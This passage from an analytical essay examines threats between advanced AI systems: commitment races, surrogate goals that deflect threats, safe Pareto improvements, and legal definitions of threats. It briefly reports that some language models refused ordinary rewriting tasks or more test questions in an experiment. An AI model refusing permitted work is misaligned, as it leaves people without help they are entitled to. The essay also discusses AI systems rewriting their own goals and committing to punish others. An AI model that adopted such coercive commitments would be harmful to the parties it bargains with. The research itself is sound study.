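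Kokotajlo argues that becoming updateless does not take an agent out of the race, because it amounts to making many commitments at once. He imagines two AI systems that each resolve, early on, to resist and heavily punish bullying. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, a different formula for dividing gains. Each means only to protect itself, but when they meet years later, they are locked into war.

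Threats and ruinous fights are fairly rare among people today, but Kokotajlo gives several reasons why the same may not be true of AI systems. People find it very hard to commit to revenge regardless of the consequences, but an AI system could do so by changing its own code. Some systems may be harder to retaliate against than humans, and a system that does not expect to meet many other powerful agents has less reason to worry about its reputation. He is not certain that the problem is serious.

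DiGiovanni applies the objection to the policy of demanding a fair share and rejecting unfair offers in proportion to their unfairness. This policy settles a dispute if almost everyone adopts it, or if the other side responds in its own best interest. He asks why a target should count on the other side responding that way. The target has deliberately chosen a policy that doesn't depend on the threatener's, and the threatener may have reasoned the same way. Two updateless agents that each ignore the other's demand are again playing Chicken with simultaneous moves.

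Sharing a decision theory would not be enough to make agents coordinate either. Two agents might both accept functional decision theory but model the situation differently, or notice different evidence about each other. Their decisions would then not be linked as the two calculators are, and one agent's fairness would not guarantee the other's. DiGiovanni still expects capable agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, but he thinks these particular arguments do not show that they will.

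Yudkowsky also proposes a procedure for agents that disagree about fairness. Each starts with the split it considers fair, then offers a series of alternatives that are worse for itself and slightly worse for the other side. The two series eventually meet at a deal that is not ideal but is better than fighting. DiGiovanni accepts that neither side could gain by inflating its demands within this procedure. But an agent that is confident its opponent will back down may refuse to take part, because an opponent that knows the worst outcome is ruled out can ask for more with less risk.

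Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) argues that the difficulty lies in what agents believe before they interact. In a comment on the essay, Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent never needs to avoid information, since it can learn anything and still respond as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but said that the earlier self still has to decide which later actions should depend on which information. An agent that lets its action depend on what the other side does can respond sensibly but may be exploited, while one that doesn't is safe from exploitation but may end up in a fight. No rule for making this choice works whatever one believes about others, so agents that start with different beliefs may choose incompatible policies.

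Soto argues that greater intelligence may not be enough for agents to solve this problem, because some tasks get harder as the agents get smarter. More intelligence makes it easier to beat a human at the board game Go, but not to beat a copy of oneself. Smarter agents will find better ways to cooperate, but also better ways to take a little more than their share, and Soto considers it an open question which effect is larger.

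### What could break the tie

The table of outcomes doesn't show which side is more likely to commit. If circumstances favour targets, refusal could still be the normal result.

Targets might help one another by keeping up a norm of refusal, even though each would rather let others do the refusing. If threateners cannot tell targets apart, the norm works in the 10/1/100 game once more than ten in eleven targets refuse. If they can, they can threaten only those that yield, and the refusers protect only themselves. Threateners might also cooperate. Targets may still have the advantage if they outnumber threateners or find it easier to trust each other, but nobody seems to have shown that either is true in general.

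Mutual transparency might stop agents from carrying out threats, even if it did not stop them from making threats, but only if at least one side inspects the other's code before committing. A threatener that foresees a refusal has no reason to go ahead. But as a reader of *Research priorities for preventing threats* pointed out, a threatener can commit without inspecting the target's code, and the target can also decline to inspect the threatener's.

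Transparency has been more successful in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where DiGiovanni notes that programs can reach mutual cooperation without any new decision theory. But both players in that game prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. A threatener and its target disagree about which outcome to aim for, because the threatener prefers a concession and the target prefers no threat.

The most ambitious reply is that a target should give nothing to agents that have made themselves unresponsive. Supporters of this view often compare such agents to boulders. It makes sense to get out of the way of a boulder that happens to be rolling down a hill. But if somebody pushed it because they expected people to jump aside, jumping aside encourages people to push more boulders. A reader's comment on *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) applied this to agents that turn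 themselves into boulders. Refusing such an agent can no longer change its behaviour, but it punishes the earlier decision to become a boulder and makes that decision less attractive to agents that expect refusal.

The post argued that capable agents are under no real time pressure. Each can think for as long as it likes before committing, provided it does not look at the other's commitment first. It also argued that small disagreements need not be disastrous. In its example, two agents are dividing a pie. Each commits to taking 51 percent and to destroying part of the other's share if its own is too small. The mutual punishment dies down, and each ends up with 47 percent.

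Three days after giving this solution a 75 percent chance of working, the post's author reported a potentially fatal flaw. A target could add an exception to its policy and yield only to agents that became unresponsive before they had any idea the exception existed. The exception would therefore not encourage anyone to become unresponsive, and it would prevent some threats from being carried out against the target, so the target has reason to add it. But if targets do add it, agents that commit early and in ignorance gain an advantage, and the race may begin again. The reader's argument could still hold if even simple agents can anticipate how more sophisticated ones will respond to them. It is hard to say whether they can, and the author became less certain that commitment races resolve fairly.

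The pie example also depends on being able to punish a little at a time. A threatener could scale down the harm it threatens, but nothing in the 10/1/100 game makes it do so, since carrying out the full harm would lower its own payoff by only 1.

### What the theory can derive so far

Yudkowsky and Soares give an exact account of mechanical blackmail, but it does not extend to a contest between two agents that both choose their policies. In a footnote, they say they prefer a version of the theory in which the agent chooses a whole policy, meaning a rule that maps situations to actions, but set it aside to keep the explanation simple. As far as they can tell, the difference matters only in problems with several agents, which include threats between two strategic agents.

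They also list larger gaps. They have no general method for determining what depends on an agent's decision procedure in the required sense. They claim the theory does at least as well as its rivals in "fair" problems, where the outcome depends only on what the agent does, but they have no formal definition of fairness. They also don't know whether the theory is the best available, or what "best" would mean.

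The 1/11 threshold does not depend on any of this. It follows from the payoffs and the assumption that the threatener knows the target's policy and responds to it. But the stronger claim, that well-designed agents will not threaten one another, needs a theory that derives this responsiveness instead of assuming it, and no such theory seems to exist. The claim is therefore a conjecture, and well-informed people disagree about it.

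Even if the conjecture is true, a ban would help targets that are not well designed in this sense. Human groups find it hard to bind themselves, and a group that could not bear to see a threat carried out will not convince anyone that it would refuse. A ban would also help with mistakes. If every target refuses, then every threat that someone makes and is committed to carrying out will be carried out, so even a low rate of misjudgement could do great harm.

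If the conjecture is false, a ban could reduce how much the target loses by refusing threats. Suppose the law imposes a penalty of 99 for carrying out a threat, and the threatener knows this before it commits. It then loses 100 instead of 1 if it carries out the threat. By the table above, the target can now yield nine times in ten without making threats profitable, and its expected loss when threatened falls from 92 to 18. But a threatener that can commit without looking at its target might also commit without looking at the law. Penalties would not deter such an agent, so an authority would have to stop it from acting.

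Even without penalties, a ban might help by giving everyone the same definition of a threat. Kokotajlo's two AI systems went to war because each had its own definition of bullying. If they had agreed on one before committing, each would have known which demands the other would resist. A waiting period before commitments became binding could serve a similar purpose, since parties could use it to compare commitments and withdraw those that clashed. Both measures would need wide agreement before the race to commit began.

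A group that gives very great weight to avoiding bad outcomes might reasonably doubt that refusing to give in to threats would deter enough of them to be worthwhile. It might then look for a way to ensure that any threat carried out harms only something it does not really care about.

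## The view that threats should be deflected onto harmless targets

A target can protect what it values by also caring about something that doesn't matter. This added concern is called a surrogate goal, and carrying out a threat against it does the target no real damage. According to *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work there in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it in a blog post the following year.

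In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann imagines a woman who wants money but cares more about staying alive, so a death threat could make her pay. She changes her goals so that she also cares strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. A threatener can now demand money by threatening to make the sphere, which she would find horrendous and might pay to prevent. But if she refuses and the threatener makes the sphere, nobody dies.

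People can't easily change what they care about, so Baumann mainly has advanced AI systems in mind. He mentions one possible human case, many people's strong reaction to the burning of flags or holy books, but calls it debatable and presumably not deliberate.

### What deflection changes in the 10/1/100 game

Suppose the target yields to 95 percent of threats. Without a surrogate, it loses 10 each time it yields and 100 each time it refuses, an average of 14.5. With a surrogate, it loses nothing real by refusing, so its average loss is 9.5. If the threatener loses 1 by carrying out either threat, it gains 9.45 on average in both cases.

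Deflection therefore makes executed threats harmless but does not reduce extortion, since the target still hands over the asset 95 times in 100. Baumann says this too, and suggests combining surrogate goals with other measures. The table shows the effect for targets that yield less often.

| How often the target yields | Target's average loss without a surrogate | Target's average loss with a surrogate | Threatener's average gain |
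| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 14.5 | 9.5 | 9.45 |
| 50% | 55 | 5 | 4.5 |
| 5% | 95.5 | 0.5 | −0.45 |

A surrogate helps most when the target rarely gives in to threats. Its refusal already deters threateners that respond to its policy, and the surrogate could make threats harmless when they come from threateners that commit without checking that policy. Refusal and deflection are therefore compatible, provided that threateners aim at the surrogate.

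The table also shows that once the surrogate is in place, the owner does best if its agent never yields, because refusing leads to no real loss. But a threatener that notices this has no reason to threaten the surrogate and may threaten the original goal instead. For the surrogate to work, the woman in the example has to fear the sphere as much as she fears death.

### What a surrogate goal must be like

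A surrogate goal should not distract its owner when nobody is making threats. Platinum spheres of exactly the right size don't occur naturally, so preventing them normally takes no effort. Baumann also suggests a dormant goal, which would make the woman mind only spheres that somebody makes to carry out a threat. This requires telling threats from trade, which he considers quite difficult.

The surrogate must also be separate from the original goal. Preventing murder would be a poor surrogate for somebody who fears death, because a single death threat would target both goals. Even with a separate surrogate, a threatener seeking maximum pressure might threaten both death and the sphere. Baumann therefore prefers a surrogate with no upper limit, such as one where larger spheres are worse, so that the threatener can increase the pressure by threatening a bigger sphere.

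Threateners have to believe in the surrogate too. If they think it is a ruse, they will threaten the original goal, leaving the target no better protected. In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann points out that this requirement conflicts with the need to avoid distraction, because observers infer what agents care about largely from how the agents act. Regularly avoiding danger suggests that someone wants to live, but a person who never does anything about platinum spheres gives no sign of hating them. She could campaign against the spheres to show that she does, but that would waste resources.

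This conflict disappears if others can inspect an agent's goals directly, as they might be able to do with advanced AI systems. But *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* mentions that transparency might also make aggressive commitments more credible and so more attractive.

Finally, Baumann wants the surrogate to make threats neither more nor less attractive to the threatener. If it made them less attractive, threateners might punish the target for adopting it. They would aim the punishment at the original goal, since that is what the target cares about when it decides whether to adopt the surrogate. If the surrogate made threats more attractive, it would encourage extortion.

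Neutrality is hard to maintain because circumstances change. Better mining might make platinum cheap, or other uses might take up the whole supply. Baumann suggests that the target could adopt a rule for picking a suitable surrogate in each situation, instead of fixing one in advance.

Private information makes neutrality harder still, because the threatener may know better than the target what it would lose by carrying out each threat. Suppose the threatener would lose 3 by making the sphere and 1 by carrying out the original threat. If the target yields to each threat 95 percent of the time, the threatener gains 9.35 on average from threatening the surrogate and 9.45 from threatening the original, so it chooses the original.

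Baumann's remedy is to make the surrogate a slightly better target. If the target yields to 96 percent of surrogate threats, the threatener gains 9.48 and switches to the surrogate. The target's average loss rises only from 9.5 to 9.6, still far below 14.5. A target that yields to ordinary threats half the time would have to yield to surrogate threats 58 percent of the time. But the target doesn't know the threatener's costs, so it has to guess how much extra to offer. If it offers too little, the threatener targets what it really values, and if it offers too much, it gives away more than necessary.

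A more ambitious version gives the agent a surrogate goal whose violation its owner would welcome. The agent would try to prevent some nearly ideal outcome, so a threatener that carried out its threat would bring that outcome about. Baumann considers this version particularly brittle. An agent that opposes what its owner wants could do a lot of damage when nobody is threatening it, so the surrogate goal would probably have to be dormant.

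### Whether an agent would keep its surrogate

Eliezer Yudkowsky independently considered a similar idea and rejected it. According to Baumann, he objected that the new goals would not be reflectively consistent, meaning that an agent that thought about them would want to change them. Once the agent truly hates platinum spheres, a threat to make one is as bad as a death threat used to be. The agent then has the same reason to protect itself from sphere threats, so it could adopt a second surrogate goal to deflect them, or delete the first so that nobody has a reason to threaten it with spheres.

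Baumann answers that the agent must commit to leaving its goals alone after the change, perhaps by valuing the new set of goals for its own sake. It is not clear how to build in such a commitment. Making any further change impossible could prevent the agent from correcting its goals when it has an unrelated reason to do so. He still doubts that the problem is insurmountable.

He also points out that an updateless agent does not need to change its goals. It takes sphere threats seriously if that is the best policy to adopt in advance. Since it never comes to hate spheres, it has no reason to deflect threats away from them.

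This seems to answer the objection, but it is demanding. An updateless agent with a surrogate must sometimes give up something valuable to prevent an event that it knows to be harmless, just as an agent with a refusal policy must sometimes accept a terrible loss that it could have avoided by giving up little.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* develops a more general theory. In it, each player has a representative play a game for them. The players trust their representatives' judgement but can't predict the outcome. They can change the instructions they give, and a change is a safe Pareto improvement if it is certain to leave no player worse off than the original instructions would have.

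In symbols, let Π(*G*) be the outcome when the representatives play a game *G*, and let **u** list what each player really gets from an outcome. A modified game *S* is a safe Pareto improvement on *G* if

**u**(Π(*S*)) ≥ **u**(Π(*G*)) with certainty

for every player. The players may be quite unable to put probabilities on either outcome.

In the paper's main example, Aliceland and Bobbesia both want a desert where geologists have found oil. Each country can send its army or only its leader, and can either demand the desert or leave it to the other. A country with an army can invade one without, so by default both send armies. With the payoffs from Oesterheld and Conitzer's 2021 draft, Aliceland's first, they then face this game:

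| | Bobbesia demands | Bobbesia refrains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Aliceland demands** | (−3, −3), war | (2, 0) |
| **Aliceland refrains** | (0, 2) | (1, 1) |

If both countries send only their leaders, conflicting demands no longer start a war and each country gets 1, while the other payoffs stay the same. The two parliaments can therefore tell their representatives to leave the armies at home, but to treat a clash between the leaders as if it were worth −3 to each side. The representatives then face the same payoffs as before, so they should make the same choices. But whenever they would have gone to war, each country actually gets 1 instead of −3, and all other outcomes are unchanged.

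The parliaments don't need to know how likely war was. In one possible solution of the game, each side demands the desert a quarter of the time, which leads to war one time in 16. In that case, the change raises each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. If the countries would never have gone to war, the change leaves them no worse off. Each parliament must make its instructions conditional on the other giving the same ones. Otherwise, either country could send its army against an unarmed neighbour.

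The argument rests on two assumptions. The first is that representatives never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, which is why both sides send their armies by default. The second is that representatives play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the options and the scale of the payoffs. Neither assumption determines who will back down. The second is more doubtful when people know which game is real, and objections to deflection often depend on whether it holds.

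Surrogate goals are a special case of safe improvements, in which the sphere plays the role of the clash between leaders. Oesterheld and Conitzer also show that some safe improvements require only one player to change its instructions. A target could therefore, in principle, adopt a surrogate goal without waiting for a treaty, which is an advantage over a ban.

### Agreeing on an improvement

The same game may allow several safe Pareto improvements, and the players may disagree about which to use. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025) offer a partial solution for players that are computer programs and can read each other's code.

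Each program starts with a default way of playing. If the defaults would lead to an outcome that both sides could improve on, each program presents a set of alternatives it would accept, which may depend on the other program. If the sets overlap, the programs carry out one of the shared alternatives. Otherwise they play their defaults.

In one example, two AI assistants are arranging a meeting. The first slot is worth 3 to one principal and 1 to the other, the second slot is worth 1 and 3, and the third is worth 1 to each. If each assistant insists on its principal's favourite, there is no meeting and both principals get 0. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, each player expects to do at least as well if it is willing to renegotiate up to a minimum. This minimum, which is 1 for each principal here, is the lowest payoff the player gets in any efficient outcome,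 meaning one where nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse.

In the 10/1/100 game, the outcome with no threat and the outcome where the target concedes are both efficient, so the minimum would be 0 for the threatener and −10 for the target. If the theorem's conditions held, the target might still lose the asset, but it would not lose 100.

A central assumption is that each player is certain the other will not punish it for being willing to renegotiate. DiGiovanni and colleagues think such punishment would be implausible, because a program willing to renegotiate treats everyone who declines exactly as its default would. The assumption may be less safe where threats are involved, because a threatener has a reason to punish those who offer an easy way out of conflict if it expects such offers to make targets bolder.

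Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, consider an outsider who decides which game others will play. The outsider can sometimes compare two games in steps. In one example, dropping a useless option from a version of Chicken should not affect how people play it, and neither should replacing every payoff *x* with 2*x* + 4. Each new payoff is higher than the one it replaces, so the last game is better for both players than the first, whoever swerves.

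Drawing such conclusions is computationally hard in general, but under natural assumptions a computer can efficiently find every valid one by applying a few simple rules. The outsider could be a lawmaker who sets the terms on which groups may bargain. The lawmaker would not have to predict or approve of who wins each dispute.

### How often safe improvements exist

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) studies token games, in which players make symbolic moves and bind themselves in advance to act on the result. The paper also considers letting players destroy some of their own utility, pay each other, or make contracts with outsiders that depend on the result.

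They tested the first two additions on 50,000 random two-player games at each size from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9 options. Both made safe improvements more common and more valuable than the earlier methods had, and payments between players helped token games most. But payments also tended to make agreeing on one improvement harder, because each side could hold out for a larger share of the gains.

Random games may be a poor guide to threats. The paper's theorems imply that neither destroying utility nor making payments helps in the 10/1/100 game. A token game must preserve the original strategic structure, so it can only shift or stretch each player's whole scale of payoffs. When there is no threat, or when a threat leads to a concession, neither side can do better without the other doing worse, so the payoffs of both outcomes must stay the same. Fixing two points on a scale fixes the rest, so the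 loss of 100 must stay the same too.

A contract with outsiders can get around this. Suppose the threatener and the target sell an outsider the right to receive 101 whenever the threatener would have carried out its threat. In those cases, the threatener doesn't carry it out, but pays the outsider 1, and the target pays the outsider 100. If everyone expects this to happen in 5 percent of cases, the right is worth 5.05, and the threatener and the target share that price. The target loses nearly as much as before, but no one creates any suffering. However, Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that players have no budget limit, whereas a real target may not have 100 to pay.

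Surrogate goals avoid the limitation in another way. The agent counts the sphere as a loss of 100 and its owner counts it as no loss, so the owner's result can improve while the agent's incentives stay the same. The owner benefits only because the two valuations differ, and has to keep them different.

### An experiment with language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether they could make agents based on language models behave as though they had the surrogate goal of preventing people from burning their own money. In one of the 101 scenarios, a fraudulent company threatens to pay to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant owner unless he buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the same amount of money instead. An agent with the right surrogate goal should yield equally often in both versions.

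The researchers compared four methods. The simplest was a prompt that explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one. The second was fine-tuning, or further training on examples of the desired responses. The third split the task across three separate conversations. The model checked for a surrogate threat in the first, rewrote it as an ordinary threat in the second, and responded to the ordinary threat in the third without seeing the surrogate. The fourth was the same, except that the researchers fine-tuned a model for the rewriting step.

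Fine-tuning matched the responses to ordinary threats most closely. The three-step method was nearly as close, and the simple prompt did much worse. The researchers measured the mean squared difference between the probabilities of yielding. A value of 0.001 corresponds to a difference of roughly 3 percentage points. The older GPT-3.5 often refused to rewrite threats, so the three-step method produced usable answers for only 55 of its 101 scenarios.

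The experiments also included 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn for reasons unrelated to threats, to check for side effects. A good method should not change the model's behaviour in these cases.

| Method | Approximate change in behaviour when there was no threat |
| --- | --- |
| Three steps | at most 1–5%, depending on the model |
| Simple prompt, with written reasoning | a bit over 5% |
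| Fine-tuning | 9% |
| Simple prompt, without written reasoning | over 10% |

The simple prompt also made Claude 3 Opus do much worse on some standard tests of ability, apparently because the model refused more questions. The prompt did not have this effect on GPT-4. Fine-tuning and the three-step method had little or no effect on these tests. Oesterheld and colleagues favour the three-step method overall.

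Small errors could still matter against a careful threatener. Suppose that in the 10/1/100 game an agent yields to 95 percent of ordinary threats but only 92 percent of surrogate threats. The threatener gains 9.45 on average from an ordinary threat and 9.12 from a surrogate threat, so a difference of 3 percentage points is enough to make it threaten the original goal instead.

Even a perfect match would leave the threatener indifferent between ordinary threats and threats against the surrogate. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that the agent could yield less often to ordinary threats. If it yielded to 90 percent of them, the threatener would gain only 8.9 from an ordinary threat and would prefer to threaten the surrogate. But a threatener that had not noticed the surrogate would still make ordinary threats, and the agent's average loss from these would rise from 14.5 to 19.

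The researchers published the results in April 2026 but did the fine-tuning in April 2024, and all the models they name are from that period or earlier. Newer models might follow a simple prompt much better, so the ranking of the methods may be out of date. The researchers also had to adjust the models' ordinary behaviour before they could test them, because some models seemed never to yield and others yielded to pointless threats as often as to real ones. The experiment therefore shows that an agent can copy its responses from one kind of threat to another, whether or not those responses are wise.

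It also provides little evidence about real bargaining, because the threatener made no choices. Each threat came from a fixed scenario, which the researchers had generated with GPT-4 and corrected by hand, and the model could only yield or refuse. A real threatener would have to believe that the surrogate goal was real and decide to threaten it. A real target might have other options, such as running its own advertisements to counter the rumours, though it is unclear what the equivalent response to a threat to burn money would be. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that future work could measure how much other agents extract with each kind of threat.

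### Deflection as a universal rule

A law could require every party to adopt surrogates and to aim threats only at them. Threateners would give up much less than under a ban, because they could still demand concessions. Part of the law would resemble disarmament, a promise not to take certain actions. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies such promises as a source of safe improvements, because others can detect a breach by watching what happens.

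The benefit could be very large for those who give bads a high weight. In Forethought's illustration with a weight of 100, executed threats make the future worse than nothing. If the same threats fell on harmless surrogates, the future would keep 99 percent of its value, losing only the 1 percent of resources the threats use up. The rule would change very little for those who mainly fear extortion.

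The parties would need to coordinate their surrogates, because one threat can pressure many parties at once. Baumann gives the example of a woman whose relatives also want her to live. If she and her relatives choose unrelated surrogates, a threat to make her sphere frightens only her, while a death threat still frightens the whole family, so the threatener may prefer the death threat. The same problem would arise with a threat to mistreat animals in a future where millions of groups care about animals.

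Giving everyone the same surrogate would not work either, because people whose original concerns overlap only partly would become exposed to threats meant for others. Baumann concludes that the parties need a shared mapping from original goals to surrogates, under which any two parties' surrogates are as similar as their original goals. Since the choice of surrogate is arbitrary, it is hard to see how groups that cannot communicate would arrive at the same mapping.

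Some groups might also have reasons to depart from it. They might choose a rare surrogate so that fewer threats affect them, or adopt one shared by groups powerful enough to prohibit threats against it. Baumann says that nobody understands threats among many parties well enough to predict the result.

A more serious objection is that people might bargain differently once they knew about the rule. Safe Pareto improvements leave everyone at least as well off only if the parties bargain as they would have without them. But a group with a surrogate loses 9.5 per threat if its agent yields 95 percent of the time, and only 0.5 if its agent yields 5 percent of the time, so it has a reason to appoint a more stubborn agent. If it does, the threatener's average result falls from a gain of 9.45 to a loss of 0.45, and the threatener would have been better off without the rule.

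This can happen without deliberate cheating. If groups with stubborn agents keep more of their resources, such agents may become more common over time. Threateners that foresaw this could refuse to accept surrogates from the start.

Defenders of the idea accept that it requires behaviour to stay the same, but they think this is often possible. Suppose two parties send lawyers to settle a dispute and agree to pay them according to the modified payoffs. A client may beg her lawyer never to give in, but the lawyer earns more by ignoring her. She could still hire a more aggressive lawyer than usual, though it may be hard to tell which lawyers are aggressive. An agent that rewrites its own goals has less room to cheat, since it makes all its later decisions with the new goals.

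These replies are most convincing for a single dispute or a single change of goals. A law meant to last would apply to groups that kept appointing new agents, knowing the rule. To enforce it fairly, an authority would have to know how often each group would have yielded if surrogates had never existed, and nobody could observe that.

Critics also ask why people don't already settle disputes this way if it works. Perhaps they do, when they shout at each other instead of fighting, but fear of the police could explain that too. Some parties might reject an improvement to appear tough or to hold out for a better one. Making conflict less damaging to the parties is also not always good for everyone else. For example, two companies could use a similar arrangement to avoid a price war that would have benefited their customers.

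A law that allowed threats against surrogates would also make extortion legal. Threateners now held back by the fear of punishment could make their demands openly, so threats might become more common even as each became less harmful. It might be better to forbid all threats but punish those against surrogates more lightly. Threateners who broke the law would then have a reason to choose the harmless target. The lighter penalty would still have to be heavy enough to deter most potential threateners.

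## Can a rule tell a threat from a trade?

Anyone who wants to ban threats, or punish some more lightly than others, must first define them. Existing law partly does this. As Forethought notes, threatening a crime is often itself a crime, and most legal systems have a concept of duress, which covers people who sign a contract unwillingly or with no reasonable alternative. But the legal concept of blackmail typically depends on harm to the victim, and Alice can mistreat animals in her own territory without harming Bob or anything he owns. Because of this gap, Forethought suspects that an objective line is hard to find.

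That inference is fairly weak, since people today mostly threaten each other's bodies, property and reputations, and lawmakers have had little reason to think about anything else. A better reason to expect trouble is that threats and offers look alike. In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Baumann points out that extortion has the same payoff structure as bargaining, because in both cases one side gives the other something to avoid an outcome that is worse for both. Every conditional threat also has the same logical form as an offer, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*. "Your money or your life" could come from a robber or from a company selling a life-saving drug. A rule therefore has to depend on something outside the proposal.

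### Five tests and six cases

Philosophers and writers on extortion have suggested several things to look at. Under each of these tests, a proposal is a threat if the statement is true:

- Baseline test: the act would leave the target worse off than it normally would be, or than it ought to be.
- Cost test: the proposer would lose by carrying out the act.
- Motive test: the proposer would not carry out the act if the target had no way to respond.
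- Forbidden-act test: the act is wrong or illegal in itself.
- Absence test: the target would prefer that the proposer had never existed.

The baseline test comes from Robert Nozick's 1969 essay "Coercion", which shaped most later work on the subject. The cost and motive tests are close to Baumann's definition of extortion. Under that definition, the threatener usually gains nothing by carrying out the threat, and the default might be what the threatener would have done if it were pursuing its own interests. The legal philosopher Mitchell Berman defends a version of the forbidden-act test. The absence test follows Forethought's remark that Bob will probably wish Alice had never been in the picture.

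The tests are easiest to compare on examples. In each of these, Alice makes a proposal to Bob:

- Suffering: she will create suffering beings, which she has no other use for, unless he hands over resources.
- Forest: she will destroy a natural forest in her own territory, which he loves and she doesn't care about, unless he pays.
- Refusal: she will not sell him a machine she has designed unless he meets her price.
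- Hunt: her people hunt animals as part of a religion they sincerely hold, and Bob finds this terrible. She offers to end the hunt if he pays.
- New values: she changes her own values so that she sincerely wants to create suffering beings, then offers to refrain if he pays.
- Retaliation: she will bomb his territory if he attacks hers.

Suppose also that the law forbids bombing others and creating beings that suffer, but allows the hunt and lets each group do what it likes with its own forests.

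| Case | Baseline | Cost | Motive | Forbidden act | Absence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Suffering | threat | threat | threat | threat | threat |
| Forest | threat if forests normally stand | threat | threat | trade | threat |
| Refusal | trade | unclear | unclear | trade | trade |
| Hunt | unclear | trade | trade | trade | threat |
| New values | unclear | trade | trade | threat | threat |
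| Retaliation | unclear | threat | threat | threat | unclear |

The tests give the same result only for the suffering case. None of them produces the ban most people would probably want, which would cover suffering, the forest and new values but allow refusal, the hunt and retaliation.

### Worse off than what?

A robber tells a passer-by that he will hurt her if she keeps her money and won't if she hands it over. The baseline test takes the half of this proposal that she likes less and compares it with what normally happens. People who keep their money normally come to no harm, so the robber is making a threat. When a salesman proposes to sell a customer a holiday, the half she likes less is that she doesn't pay and gets no holiday. People who don't pay for a holiday normally don't get one, so the salesman is making an offer.

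The test becomes unclear when what is normal differs from what is right. In one of Nozick's examples, a slave owner who regularly beats his slave proposes to spare him one day's beating in return for a task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen. Nozick uses whichever baseline the target prefers. The slave prefers the one without beatings, so Nozick counts the proposal as a threat.

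The hunt has the same structure. Alice's people have always hunted, so by the normal baseline she is offering Bob an improvement. Bob thinks animals should be left alone, so by his moral baseline she is demanding money to stop doing wrong. If Bob may choose the baseline, anyone who disapproves of a neighbour's way of life can treat an offer to change it as extortion. Nozick could rely on his readers to agree that beating slaves is wrong, but groups with rival values disagree about what is wrong.

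Later philosophers have proposed other baselines. Michael Gorr would let the target's preferences decide in every case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that customers would prefer free electricity, so under Gorr's rule a company that cuts off people who don't pay would be coercing them. Alan Wertheimer, whose book on coercion is the standard work, asks whether the proposer would make the target worse off than the target ought to be, which often means violating its rights. To use this baseline, groups would first have to agree on everyone's rights, including whether Bob has a right that no animals suffer in Alice's territory, which is most of what they disagree about.

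### If Alice had never existed

Harry Frankfurt objected that normal conditions make an unstable baseline. *Coercion* (2026), a lecture handout, gives the example of a merchant who raises his prices. His customers are worse off than before, but he is only making them a poorer offer. Frankfurt's "subtraction baseline" is roughly the situation without what the proposer contributes. Without the merchant, the customers would have nothing to buy, so even his higher price counts as an offer.

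The absence test compares Bob's situation with what it would be if Alice had never lived. It handles the refusal case well, because without Alice there would be no machine. It also explains why the origin of the forest matters. A natural forest would exist without her, so threatening to destroy it leaves Bob worse off than he would be in her absence. If she had planted the trees, Bob would have had no forest without her, and her demand would count as an offer to keep it standing.

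However, the test counts far too many offers as threats. Bob hates the hunt of Alice's people and would rather they had never existed, so their offer to stop hunting counts as a threat. The test would also rule out some of the trades that Forethought hopes for. In one of its examples, most people care little about the welfare of digital beings, and a minority that does care bargains with the majority to improve it. The minority might well prefer that the majority had never existed, yet still be glad to make the deal. In a finite universe, every group also uses resources that others could have used, so most groups may have some reason to wish that other groups had never existed.

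The test can miss threats too. If Alice has been a good trading partner for centuries, Bob may be glad she exists even after she extorts something from him.

Under a better version of the test, a proposal is a threat if Bob would prefer that Alice had been unable to make it. He would prefer that she had been unable to demand payment for not creating suffering, because she would then have had no reason to create any. He would still want her to be able to sell him an end to the hunt, because otherwise the hunt would have continued. This test gives the desired answer in both cases, but applying it requires knowing what Alice would have done if she couldn't make the proposal, which is very close to what one must know to apply the motive test.

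### What the proposer would have done anyway

The cost and motive tests both separate the hunt from the threat to create suffering. Alice's people gain from hunting and would do it even if Bob could not respond. But Alice loses something by creating suffering, and she would do it only to pressure Bob.

Both tests can classify ordinary haggling as a threat. Suppose the machine is worth 4 to Alice and 10 to Bob, and he offers 6. She would accept if that were his final offer, but she says she will walk away unless he pays 8. Walking away would cost her the 2 she could have gained, and she would do it only to influence him, so her demand counts as a threat under both tests. But if she does walk away, Bob is no worse off than if they had never met. A rule could exclude haggling by adding a baseline to the motive test, so that it covers only acts that leave the target worse off than if the two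 parties had no dealings.

This combination is probably the best definition available, but it depends on a fact that nobody can observe. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) describes the same difficulty in honest deals. In its example, Victoria cares most about animals and Paul about global poverty, so she agrees to give 1 percent of her income to fight poverty if he becomes a vegetarian. Each needs factual trust, the belief that the other will keep the agreement, and what Ord calls counterfactual trust, the belief that the other would not have done the same thing without it. If Paul was about to give up meat anyway, Victoria's payment does nothing for animals.

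Factual trust can be established in familiar ways. Victoria can show Paul her receipts, and each can set aside money that they lose if they break the deal. Ord thinks contract law cannot provide counterfactual trust, and even Paul may not know what he would have eaten in five years' time without the deal. The problem is smallest when a deal lasts only a short time, such as a year, and the parties are friends or know each other's character. Groups with alien values making agreements about whole galaxies would have neither advantage.

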